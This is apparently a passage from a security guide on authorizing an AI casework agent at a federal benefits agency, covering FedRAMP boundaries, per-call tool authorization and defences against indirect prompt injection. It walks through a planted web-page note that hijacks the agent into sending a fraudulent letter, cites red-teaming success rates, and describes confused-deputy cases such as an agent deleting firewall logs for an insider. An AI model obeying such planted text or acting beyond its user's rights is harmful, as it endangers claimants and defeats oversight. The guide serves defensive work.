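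Placement then depends on who is responsible for the component. The hosted model is the component most likely to cause disagreement. Precision Federal, a consultancy, writes that agencies almost always put the model endpoint inside the boundary and the FedRAMP service outside. That advice is hard to follow when the model endpoint is the FedRAMP service. FedRAMP's preview of the agency rules refers to a federal information system "that includes the cloud service offering in its boundary." This fits OMB's definition better, because nobody has accepted the risk of sending case files to the model until the agency's own official does. With the model inside the boundary, the agency can still rely on the certification package for the safeguards that the provider maintains, and doesn't have to inspect the provider's data centre.

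The translation server is different because the agent can do most of its job without it. It fits NIST's category of an external service, which a system uses but which isn't part of the system. That classification doesn't make it acceptable to send letters to the company. FedRAMP's guidance on which services need certification leaves out an address checker that answers "match" or "no match" and then discards the data, but it covers an identity service that collects and stores people's personal details. A company that receives whole letters about benefits looks more like the identity service, especially if it keeps copies. Until an official has authorized the translation tool, the harness should block it or restrict it to blank form letters.

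The same guidance exempts systems that only one agency uses, so the casework agent itself needs an ATO but no FedRAMP certification.

The agency's own logs hold as much case data as its files do, because they record the questions, the retrieved documents and the tool results. They therefore need care, even though FedRAMP's definition of customer data leaves out provider-generated telemetry. If the model provider also stores the text of requests, that text remains federal customer data because the agency supplied it. Under FedRAMP's definitions, generative output does not count as a factual record of a system's state, and providers must not use it to produce "deterministic telemetry," which means verifiable data collected directly from the source. The agency would do well to adopt the same rule and have the harness write the log, because a model's summary of its own actions may be wrong.

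Each placement also needs a flow record. For the address lookup, it might read: "The harness sends a claimant number to the address system. The address system returns a postal address. The harness passes the address to the hosted model with this request and later requests in the same task. The address system is outside the boundary because it has its own ATO." The third sentence is easy to forget, and it is the only one that involves a company outside the government.

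### A coding agent on an agency laptop

The benefits agency's developers want a coding agent to help maintain the harness. A program installed on their laptops would read source files, send parts of them to a hosted model, and edit files or run commands in response to the model's tool calls.

Under the 2021 guidance, the provider's assessor would have tested that program. The guidance said that components which a provider supplies and which run in the customer's environment, such as "data collectors, clients or agents," should be inside the provider's boundary and part of the assessment. The Minimum Assessment Scope reverses this by placing software that a provider delivers separately for installation on agency systems entirely outside FedRAMP, unless the provider and agency share responsibility for operating it. The new rule also mentions "agents," probably in the older sense of small background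 programs that collect data for a monitoring service, but the wording also fits a coding agent that runs on a laptop.

The provider's assessor therefore examines the hosted model, and the agency has to assess the program on the laptop under whichever ATO covers its developers' machines. A provider may include security material about installed software in its certification package, but it must keep that material separate and clearly marked. FedRAMP does not certify the installed software.

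This division leaves the agency with the harder part, the program on the laptop, which contains the harness. A vendor wrote this harness and will probably update it often, whereas the agency wrote the harness of its casework agent and can read the code.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* allows agencies to use the company's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, with the certified service on several conditions. Agencies must install version 0.143.0-alpha.38, use OpenAI's configuration file unmodified, sign in with a key from a FedRAMP-enabled account and send all requests to a government endpoint. They must also confirm that their own device-management settings don't override any of these requirements. The conditions give an agency's assessors one fixed version to examine, but they don't establish what the program can do on a particular laptop, where it may run with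 the developer's own access to files, passwords and internal networks. The supported version is also an alpha pre-release, so the agency should expect to repeat at least part of the assessment when OpenAI moves to the next one.

Running a coding agent on the provider's machines would shift more of the assessment to the provider, but more of the agency's source code would leave the agency's systems. OpenAI (2026) said in April that agencies would soon be able to use Codex Cloud through their FedRAMP workspaces.

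The benefits agency should assess a coding assistant's installed program whether the code it works on is private or public. FedRAMP's guidance on coding assistants could mislead an agency here, because it settles only whether the cloud service needs certification. Under that guidance, using an assistant on a private code repository falls within the programme because the assistant receives controlled information. Using one on entirely public code falls outside, and FedRAMP compares this to an advanced web search. That comparison works for confidentiality, and for an assistant that only answers questions. But an agent that edits files and runs commands can damage a laptop, or read something else stored on it, even if all the code it works on is public.

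### Live web search in a certified service

The agency could buy search from a certified provider instead of building its own web fetcher. Will (2026) reported on 3 November, in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, that Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, had become the first company to earn a Class C certification that fully complies with the 2026 rules. Class C roughly corresponds to the old moderate level. Perplexity's announcement describes "live web search and source-cited answers within its certified environment."

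There is little to compare it with so far. Will counted seven 20x certifications in Class A, the entry level, and twelve pilot-phase certifications in Class B. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the legal software Filevine and about a dozen other products held pilot certifications in Class C. No product had a full 20x certification in Class B or D, though nearly 100 had started the process.

The open web cannot be part of anyone's certified environment, so the word "within" in Perplexity's announcement needs interpretation. Under the scope test, the programs that receive an agency's question, search an index and fetch pages are clearly in scope because they handle federal customer data. A strict reading of the test's second condition could also include any site the service visits, since a page with planted instructions could affect the integrity of an answer. But no provider could document four facts about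 each of those sites. The sensible reading is that the certification covers Perplexity's search machinery but not the trustworthiness of the content it retrieves.

CIOL's *Perplexity Secures Government-Wide Contract to Deliver Enterprise AI* describes a government package that offers GPT, Claude and Gemini alongside Perplexity's own model, Sonar, and links them to a web index and an agency's internal systems. If an agency's question goes to another company's model, that model handles federal customer data, so Perplexity has to document the four facts about it. Perplexity's *Getting started with FedRAMP 20x Secure Configuration* recommends that agencies leave the standard set of model providers switched on unless a policy forbids it, but tells them to enable only those connectors to services such as Google Drive or Slack that they have reviewed.

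The public record of the certification gives little detail on these points. Earlier in 2026, when the service was still in Class B, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* gave its status, class and number of authorizations but did not list services or third parties. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reported three authorizations and a status date of 28 October from the updated listing. It also quoted the assessor, 360 Advanced, as having examined security indicators "within the minimum assessment scope," but did not identify the resources in that scope.

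According to a FedRAMP change log (2026), product pages in the FedRAMP Marketplace gained a "Third-Party Resources" tab on 2 November. The tab lists the third-party resources within a service's Minimum Assessment Scope, separates certified from uncertified ones and shows how the provider uses each. Since 10 November, the pages have also described each certified service. Before the benefits agency relies on Perplexity's certificate, it should check the tab for the model companies and any outside supplier of the search index. If a model is missing, the agency should ask Perplexity why and switch that model off until it has an answer.

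OpenAI made a different choice for its own Class C pilot service, the government version of ChatGPT, which searches an index of stored pages instead of fetching live ones. Results may therefore be out of date, and some pages may be missing. Stored pages make the data flows easier to describe, because a question need not trigger a request to an outside website. However, they are no more trustworthy than live pages, because the index can also contain an attacker's text. The benefits agency could accept stored pages, and the simpler diagram, for looking up a clinic's telephone number, which rarely changes.

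## Connecting tools and permitting each call

With the boundary drawn around the runtime, most of the casework agent's tools are connections to systems that someone else runs. The agency needs an accurate record of those connections and an agreement covering each one. It also needs software that decides whether to allow each tool call the model requests, because an agreement can permit address lookups in general but can't stop the agent from looking up an address that the caseworker has no reason to see.

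### From a list of tools to a catalogue

So far the agency has a list with the name and purpose of each tool, which gives an assessor little to check. A catalogue entry adds the owner, the data that go in and come back, the power to read or write, the credential, the approved version and the agreement that covers the connection. The entries for three of the twelve tools might look like this:

| | Case record update | Code sandbox | Translation server |
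|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Manager of the case management system | The agent's own team | An outside company |
| Data sent | Case number, field, new value | A program and figures from the case | Text of a letter |
| Data returned | Confirmation or error | The program's output | Translated text |
| Power | Write | Runs code, changes no records | Changes no agency records, but could keep what it receives |
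| Credential | Token for one user and one task | None | Key that the company issues |
| Version | Interface version and description fingerprint | Version of the sandbox software | Description fingerprint only |
| Agreement | Exchange terms in both security plans | Entry in the agent's security plan | Contract, not yet signed |
| Status | Approved | Approved | Blocked |

The harness should load this catalogue as its list of permitted tools. If developers keep one list for the assessor and another in the harness's configuration, the two will eventually differ.

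The entry on a tool's power has to reflect what its credential allows, regardless of the tool's name. If a "case record lookup" connects through an account with editing rights, a single programming mistake could let it change records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot with overly broad permissions, which can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

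Versions are harder to control for tools that the harness reaches through MCP. The operator of a remote MCP server can reword a tool's description, add an input or replace the program behind it without changing the agency's software. The wording matters because, according to the same guidance, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The harness can compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from the exact text of the description and the expected inputs, and block the tool if the fingerprint no longer matches the approved one. The fingerprint stays the same if the operator replaces only the program, so the agency also needs a contract that requires the operator to announce changes.

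### Six controls and the agreements they call for

Six controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue apply most directly to tool connections:

- **CM-8, system component inventory,** requires an accurate list of the system's components that doesn't count components belonging to another system. The connector for case management goes on the agent's list, and the case management system stays on its own.
- **CA-3, information exchange,** requires the agency to approve exchanges with other systems under some form of agreement. The agency must document each interface, its security requirements and each side's responsibilities, and review the agreements periodically. This covers the eight internal interfaces.
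- **CA-9, internal system connections,** requires the agency to authorize and document connections among components of one system, end them under conditions it has set, and review whether it still needs them. The harness's links to the sandbox and the launcher fall here.
- **SA-9, external system services,** requires the agency to hold outside providers to its security and privacy requirements, settle who oversees them, and monitor their compliance. It applies to the translation company. The agency should apply it to the model provider too, even though the model is inside the boundary.
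- **AC-3, access enforcement,** requires the system to enforce the access that the agency has approved. A written rule with no mechanism behind it doesn't satisfy AC-3.
- **AC-6, least privilege,** limits access to what assigned tasks require. It covers processes that act on behalf of users as well as the users themselves, so it applies to an agent as written.

Under CA-3, NIST lets an agency describe the exchange in the two systems' security plans, instead of in a separate agreement, if one official authorizes both systems. Two officials within the same agency can also choose to do this. In either case, the description has to include the onward flow from the harness to the model provider, which older agreements about caseworkers' screens would not have needed to cover. The owner of each connected system should know about that flow and approve it.

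An MCP server on the agency's own machines can be a component of the agent's system, and CA-9 then covers the link. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network and security company Cloudflare, treats a remote MCP server as a separate enforcement boundary, with onward connections that the agent's harness doesn't control. The contract with the translation company should therefore specify where letters go after they arrive, how long anyone keeps them, how quickly the company must report a breach, and how the agency can cut off access.

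### The check on every call

AC-3 and AC-6 need a mechanism, and for an agent the natural place is the harness, which already stands between the model's request and the tool. A full check could go like this:

1. The harness looks up the requested tool in the catalogue. If the tool is missing, or its fingerprint has changed, the harness refuses.
2. It takes the user's identity from the caseworker's login session and the agent's identity from the credential that the agency issued. It takes neither from the context window, because any document could contain the words "this user is a supervisor."
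3. It reads the task record, which the caseworker's request created at the start. The record states which case the task concerns and which kinds of action it needs.
4. It freezes the request, including every argument, so that nothing can alter the request between the check and the call.
5. It sends the user, agent, task, tool and arguments to a policy engine, an ordinary program that applies the agency's current rules. If no rule permits the call, the answer is no.
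6. If the answer is yes, the harness calls the tool with exactly the request it checked. Where the rules demand a person's approval, it waits for that first.
7. It logs the request, the decision and the version of the rules, including for calls it refused.

After the model requests a call, it has no part in deciding whether the call is permitted. Its reason for the call doesn't affect the result, whether that reason is excellent or comes from an attacker.

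Commercial products already take a similar approach. *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, guidance that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, built around its own products, describes a gateway that evaluates every tool request before the tool runs. Its rules can refer to the user's role, the tool's inputs and conditions such as the time of day, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. One example rule lets clinicians reschedule appointments only for their own patients. The gateway also has a mode that records decisions without enforcing them, so developers can test rules on live traffic. An assessor should confirm that this mode is off, because otherwise the logs could show a refusal for a call that went through.

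MCP doesn't supply this check by itself. Its standard method controls who may connect to a server over the web, but Silverlock notes that the method sets no rules for individual tools or arguments. A product that "supports MCP authorization" may therefore let every connected user call every tool.

The logic of the check fits in one line. Let U be the actions that the user may take, A the actions that the agency allows the agent, and K the actions that the task needs. The permitted actions E are those in all three sets:

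E = U ∩ A ∩ K

An action such as "correct the date of birth in case 4471" includes its arguments, so the sets are much more specific than a list of tools. The harness must also work out all three sets using the rules in force at the time of each call.

### Why an approval goes stale

Many programs check permission once, when they start or when a user logs in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. In their example, an agent sorts customer support requests and looks up accounts. Its owner adds a third-party scheduling component and gives it broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over that component, the agent keeps relying on its stored approvals and makes account changes that should each have needed a fresh check.

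Approvals can also become outdated without an attacker. Suppose a caseworker asks the agent at 9:00 to review forty files and correct errors, and each file takes two minutes. At 9:20, when the agent has finished ten files, a supervisor withdraws the caseworker's permission to change records. If the harness checked permission only at 9:00, the agent can still change the other thirty. If the harness checks on each call, the next attempted change fails.

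The per-call check narrows this gap but may not close it. If the policy engine refreshes its copy of staff permissions every fifteen minutes, it could allow changes until 9:35. Tokens, the data a program presents to show that it may use a service, can also cause a delay. If the harness checks nothing and the case management system accepts an hour-long token without checking whether it is still valid, the withdrawal could take up to an hour to take effect. The security plan should state the longest delay the agency will accept, and an assessor can test this by timing a withdrawal.

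### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights uses to do what they couldn't do directly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use a procurement scenario as their main example. In it, attackers send an over-privileged agent carefully worded requests, and it approves payments that an ordinary user couldn't. Other agents have come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions, so the damage can spread.

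The same guidance describes a simpler case in which no tool is broken. An agent that installs software updates can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might have exposed the insider.

In terms of the formula, the update agent's owner checked A but ignored U, so the insider could take every action through the agent that it could take and they couldn't. Checking U too would have stopped the deletion, because the insider had no right to touch firewall logs.

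That fix helps less in the procurement case. The agent there works autonomously, so many of its actions may have no user whose rights the harness could look up. Even if an employee started the task, that employee could be allowed to approve payments. The harness therefore has to rely mostly on the task limit K. A task to "chase the supplier about a late delivery" needs email and perhaps the contract's text, and a request to approve a payment would fall outside that task no matter who sent it.

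### Whose name goes on the call

The case management system also has to know who is calling, and the agency can arrange this in three ways.

The quickest way to connect a tool is through a shared service account, one login that the agent uses for everybody. The account needs enough rights for the most powerful caseworker, so everyone else who uses the agent gets those rights too unless the harness stops them. AWS lists this among the patterns to avoid, because the systems behind the tools can't apply each user's limits. Service accounts also tend to depend on a fixed key. *Back to the Future*, NIST's August 2026 blog post on identity for agents, points out that such a key doesn't prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A shared account is still reasonable for the eligibility rules, which every caseworker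 may read and which contain nothing about claimants.

The agent could instead log in with the caseworker's own credentials. The case management system then applies the caseworker's limits to the agent, which removes the confused deputy problem. But the agent also receives rights that the task doesn't need, and the system logs the agent's actions as the caseworker's. If a claimant appeals against a wrong entry, nobody can tell from that log whether a person made it. NIST calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts. It raises a similar objection to agents that run on a laptop under the user's local account, as the agency's coding agent might.

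The third choice gives the agent its own identity and lets the user delegate limited authority to it. The token for a call then names the agent, the caseworker it acts for, and the task. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting limited access, has an extension called token exchange that can produce such a token. Another extension, DPoP, ties the token to a secret key that the harness holds, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. Silverlock recommends both extensions. It warns, however, that DPoP's proof covers the web address and type of request but not the arguments. A valid proof therefore doesn't show that the case number is the one the harness checked, so the harness has to freeze the request.

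Delegated identity is the best choice for tools that handle case data. NIST also wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. Delegated identity takes more work than the other two options. An older case management system may accept only ordinary accounts, so the connector has to translate the token into a login and the agency must again trust its own harness. Tasks that run overnight, with no caseworker present, must use the standing authority of a named person.

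The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving agents short-lived identities tied to verifiable facts, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model. A system would verify these facts again at each critical operation. The agency could verify its own harness this way, but it would depend on the provider to confirm which version of the hosted model is running.

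### One call for a user who may only read

A trainee caseworker may read case records but not change them. The trainee asks the agent whether case 4471 is complete. The agent finds that the date of birth in the record differs from the one on the birth certificate, and the model requests a correction. Nobody has attacked the system, and the correction may be right.

| What the harness examines | In this call | Result |
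|---|---|---|
| Tool | Case record update, approved version | Pass |
| Agent | The casework agent may use this tool | Pass |
| Task | The review of case 4471 allows clerical corrections | Pass |
| Arguments | Case 4471, date of birth, a valid date | Pass |
| User, under the current policy | Trainee with read access only | Refuse |

The harness sends nothing to the case management system. It logs the refusal and returns an error to the model, which can tell the trainee to ask a colleague with write access. If the model tries again with a different explanation, the harness refuses again.

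Suppose a programming mistake made the harness skip the last row. With a shared service account, the change would go through and the record would name only the agent. With the trainee's own credentials, the case management system would refuse the change. It would also refuse the change with a delegated token, provided it reads the trainee's name in the token and applies the trainee's limits. The agency should require this second check wherever the connected system can perform it, because otherwise one mistake in the harness affects every user.

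Asking the trainee to click "approve" would add nothing, since people can't approve what they have no right to do. Even for caseworkers with write access, approval prompts are a limited safeguard. AWS wants human review of operations that change data, send emails or move money. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, as some already do when attackers flood them with login prompts. To keep prompts rare enough for caseworkers to read, the agency could require approval for changes that affect a payment and let the agent correct a telephone number without it.

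### NIST's project on agent identity

No finished federal guide tells the agency how to build all this. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. Their concept paper lists five areas of interest:

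- identifying agents, so that access systems can tell them from people;
- granting rights to agents and enforcing the limits;
- linking an agent to the particular user who delegated authority to it;
- logging an agent's actions under its own identity;
- tracking where prompts and data came from, so that access decisions can take the origin into account.

The paper starts from existing standards. Besides MCP and OAuth, the candidates include SPIFFE, a framework that gives running software a cryptographic identity, and Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and rules in a single graph. The casework agent fits the proposed scope because the project focuses on agents that an organization runs for itself and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

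Much of the paper consists of questions, some of which the benefits agency must answer before its official signs. For example, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses by the April comment deadline, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has since issued several smaller pieces. The August post reviewed bad habits that commenters had raised, such as shared credentials and overly broad access. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. They cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, as Jadhav (2026) reported in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The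 guidelines are the most directly usable result so far, although they deal with tokens in general. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

The project is still at an early stage. Its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and links to a summary of the responses. NIST now takes feedback on a rolling basis and has yet to publish the draft project description. An authorizing official can use the concept paper as a list of topics to ask about, but can't cite it as a requirement that the agency has met.

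Industry comments on a separate NIST request about securing agents reached similar conclusions. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) found that respondents agreed NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of the respondents that called for special agent identities, such as Okta, sell identity products, which is a reason to discount their support a little. But NIST, which has no product to sell, also wants agents to have their own identities.

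### Cloudflare's design and the harm that single checks miss

Calls that each pass a correct check can still cause harm together. Suppose a caseworker asks the agent for the phone number of a claimant's clinic. The agent reads the case record, which the caseworker is allowed to see. The model then requests the search page of the clinic's website, which is on the approved list, and puts the claimant's name and diagnosis in the web address. The clinic's server, and perhaps a company that runs it, now has a record linking the claimant's illness to a benefits agency.

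The harness permits both calls. The agency should add a rule that web requests must not contain a claimant's name, but the rule can miss a misspelled name or a description that identifies someone without naming them. The underlying problem is that the harness checks the web request without regard to what the agent has already read.

Silverlock proposes including that history in the check. In Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, someone defines a template for each type of task in advance. When a task starts, the system limits the agent to what the template, the user's rights, the agent's rights and the data owner's rules all allow. This limit is the agent's ceiling, and it works much like U ∩ A ∩ K. During the task, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can only lower the ceiling. For example, the agency might declare that reading a case record removes access to all outside websites, in which case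 the clinic search would fail regardless of its wording.

An agent can make several calls at once, so if the case record reached the model before the websites were closed off, the agent could send a web request in between. The ratchet therefore holds back the record until every component that enforces the rules has confirmed the new limits. If any component fails to respond, the agent doesn't get the record.

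This protection would block the casework agent from using the web fetcher in nearly all its tasks, because they begin with a case record. The model allows a separate task to look up the clinic, but information from a protected source stays protected when it enters the new task. Someone would therefore have to approve a step that releases only the clinic's name. A list of clinics kept inside the agency might be a simpler way to find a telephone number.

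Cloudflare's model is one vendor's design, and the company sells the kind of network services it relies on. Silverlock presents it as a reference architecture, so the agency would have to work out many details itself. One is whether a supervisor's withdrawal of a permission halfway through a task takes effect at once, given that the system sets the ceiling at the start. The paper acknowledges that the ratchet will block harmless work along with harmful work, and that it doesn't prove that every permitted output is safe.

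The ratchet works poorly for the misdirected medical report, because issuing letters is the agent's job and the agency can't remove that tool every time the agent reads a file. That case still needs a rule that matches documents to claimants. Limits that reset with each task also miss harm that builds up across tasks. A caseworker could compile a list of 500 claimants' addresses by asking for one address in each of 500 tasks, and each task would look like ordinary work. To catch that, the agency has to count lookups per user over days or weeks, and someone has to decide how many are too many. Booth and colleagues asked for advice on the related problem of judging how sensitive data becomes when an agent combines it, and whether the user may see the result.

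## Handling content fetched from outside

The per-call check shows the harness who is asking, which tool the model requested and which case the task concerns, but not why the model made the request. The model may be acting on a sentence from a web page that the agent has just read, and an attacker may have written that sentence.

Most defences at the edge of a network check where data comes from and what form it has. A firewall checks addresses, and a web form rejects letters in a field meant for numbers. Text that gets past them does little harm to ordinary software, which stores or displays it. A language model, however, responds to what the text means, and the text can be an instruction. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests the security of AI models, calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

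Fetched text is a problem for the authorization boundary because anyone who can put words where the agent will read them gains some influence over components inside the boundary, without needing an account, malware or a connection to the agency's network. The data-flow diagram may correctly show web pages entering through the fetcher, but few readers would guess from it that a page can result in a letter.

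### From a clinic's web page to a claimant's letter

A caseworker asks the agent to find a clinic's telephone number and to write to a claimant whose medical report is missing. The task could go wrong like this:

1. The model requests the clinic's contact page. The site is on the approved list and the request contains nothing about the claimant, so the harness allows it.
2. The clinic's server returns the page, which has a section for visitors' comments. An attacker has left a note there for anyone who handles benefit claims. It tells them to have medical reports sent to a new address.
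3. The harness adds the whole page to the context window, next to the developers' instructions and the caseworker's question.
4. The model treats the note as part of its task. It requests a letter that asks the claimant to send the report to the new address.
5. The harness checks the request. The caseworker may issue letters, the agent may issue them too, and the task calls for one. The letter goes to the right claimant about the right case, so the harness allows it.
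6. The agent's answer gives the telephone number and confirms that the letter has gone out.

The claimant then posts a medical report to a stranger. The rule that matches documents to claimants doesn't prevent this, because the letter contains nobody else's document. The task limit would have blocked the letter if the caseworker had asked only for the telephone number, but here the caseworker wanted a letter sent, and the note changes its content.

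### What three controls require of a web page

SC-7, boundary protection, requires the agency to monitor and control communications at the system's external interfaces and to connect to outside networks only through managed devices, such as firewalls. The agency can also select stricter additions, called enhancements. One denies all traffic by default and allows only exceptions. Another routes traffic through a proxy server, which NIST says can hold lists of authorized and unauthorized websites.

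SC-7 is the natural basis for the agency's list of approved sites, and that list limits which servers the fetcher can contact. But the clinic's page came from an approved server, in a valid format, in reply to the agency's own request. The harmful letter left through the letter system and the post, so it never passed through the web proxy.

SI-10, information input validation, requires the agency to check that inputs are valid, for example in length, characters and range of values. In NIST's example, a field for numbers from 1 to 100 rejects 387 and "abc". Such rules can't catch the attacker's note in a web page, because the note is an ordinary paragraph in correct English.

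The discussion of SI-10 describes the underlying danger, which is that software may treat an attacker's data as commands. Databases have a good remedy, the parameterized interface, which NIST lists under the enhancement on injection prevention. It sends the command and the data separately, so the data can't change what the command means. A model's context window has no equivalent, because the instructions and the data are both text. Developers can mark a web page as untrusted and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it, but the model still has to interpret the marking correctly every time.

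SI-10 is more useful when the agency needs only a small, regular piece of the page. A telephone number has a known length and contains no sentences. If software passes on the number and discards everything else, the note never reaches the model that writes the letter.

AC-4, information flow enforcement, comes closest to addressing the problem. One of its enhancements compares labels on the information with labels on its source and destination, and responds to any flow that the rules don't explicitly allow. Another lets the rules change with conditions, and an agency could treat the arrival of a web page as a change in conditions. Together they could support a rule such as "While text from the web is in the context window, the agent may not issue letters."

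Labels are the weak point because a page can enter the model marked "untrusted," but the model's output is new text with no label. NIST advises organizations that rely on metadata to consider whether it is accurate, whether anyone could alter it and how firmly it is bound to the data. A model that rewrites a paragraph breaks that binding, so the harness has to track the labels outside the model. NIST also notes that ordinary commercial products generally lack the more advanced kinds of flow enforcement, so the agency should expect to build some of that enforcement itself.

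The agency will get little help from federal guidance for now. NIST's project page still lists the overlay for single agents only as a proposed use case, with no draft. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems that focuses on agents and the matching defences, with comments open until 18 December. The agency can use the taxonomy's standard terms in its risk assessment, but an assessor can't use it to determine whether a particular harness satisfies AC-4.

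### How often the attacks work

The best-known government figures come from tests CAISI published in January 2025 of an agent that ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public framework that simulates settings such as an office and a bank. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust any product whose vendor has tested it only against known attacks.

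For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, a public competition in which participants tried to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. Eighteen used agents with tools, fifteen used coding agents and eight used agents that operate a computer screen. In each, the agent was partway through a harmless task, and the participant could write text in one place that an attacker might plausibly control, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and give a final answer that revealed nothing about it. Like the misleading letter, the harmful actions were close to the agent's ordinary work.

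The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at least once, including one from Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The ranking of models is less reliable than the general result, because participants chose which models to attack and most models, though not Gemini, ran with extended reasoning switched off.

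These rates could overstate or understate the danger to the benefits agency. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, which few real attackers would, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But most scenarios counted an attack as a failure if the agent's answer revealed it, and a letter that has already been sent can harm a claimant even if the caseworker then learns about it. The rates also include beginners' attempts, and successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants weren't running out of ideas.

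A low rate per attempt is also less comforting when the attacker can leave the text in place. Every task that reads the clinic's page is another attempt. If each has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* tasks goes wrong is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding on each task, the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 140 tasks, or in eight tasks if the rate is 8.5%. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. Some attacks nearly always work on a given model and others hardly ever do. In CAISI's 2025 tests, trying each of five attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas independent tries would have brought it very close to 100%.

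An attacker doesn't need access to the agency's agent to develop an attack that works on it. They could practise on a robust model that anyone can use, then try the result on the agency's agent. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

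All 13 models date from 2025, so none of these rates was measured on the model the agency would buy in December 2026. A newer model is not necessarily safer, because robustness was only weakly related to capability in the competition. The organizers planned quarterly rounds and offer to test models on their full benchmark. The agency should ask its provider for a result on the exact version it will use.

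### Defences and what they guarantee

The defences differ most in what they still guarantee when an attacker finds wording nobody has seen before. The guarantees below assume that the software behind each defence works correctly.

| Defence | What holds whatever the text says | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed sites | The fetcher contacts only listed servers | An attack from a listed site |
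| Filter | Nothing | Any attack that the filter misses |
| Separating reading from acting | Fetched text can't add an action or choose a different tool | False facts in the fields that the plan takes from the page |
| Tracking where data came from | Data from untrusted sources can't reach the actions that policy closes to it | Harm that the policy doesn't cover |

**Allowed sites.** The value of a list of allowed sites depends on who can write on them. A page that only a clinic's staff can edit is a much better entry than one with public comments or advertisements, so the agency should list individual pages where it can. The proxy also has to check redirects, or a listed page could send the fetcher to an unlisted one. The list keeps out most of the web and also limits where a hijacked agent could send case data, which may be the greater benefit. Additions to the list are changes to the system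 and need some form of review.

**Filters.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend filters that look for malicious instructions, but they describe input controls in general as a partial mitigation. That seems right, since Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) raises the same objection to protective prompts and to training models to resist, since neither offers a formal guarantee against an attacker who adapts. A filter is still worth having because it costs little and can alert staff to a poisoned page, but the security plan shouldn't present it as the mechanism that enforces AC-4.

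**Separating reading from acting.** The six agencies also recommend splitting an agent's work into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator," with clear boundaries between them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a strict version of this idea. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data. It writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order.
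2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step needs something from a web page, it gives the page to a quarantined model, which can't call any tools.
3. The quarantined model returns a value, and the interpreter records where that value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their origins against the security policy, and it blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

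For the clinic task, the program might fetch the contact page, extract a telephone number, look up the claimant's address, fill in the standard letter about a missing report and send it. The attacker's note reaches only the quarantined model. The program takes the return address from the standard letter and has no step that replaces it with an address from the web. The note could still lead the quarantined model to return a false telephone number, and a claimant who calls it might reach a fraudster. A format check wouldn't prevent this, because the false number would have a valid format.

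*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while its performance on the tasks remained comparable. CAISI's experience with AgentDojo is a reason to be wary of good scores on its standard attacks, but that worry applies less to CaMeL because the interpreter doesn't have to recognize an attack to block it. The policy matters more, because if the agency's policy let any text from the web into the body of a letter, CaMeL would let the attacker's address through.

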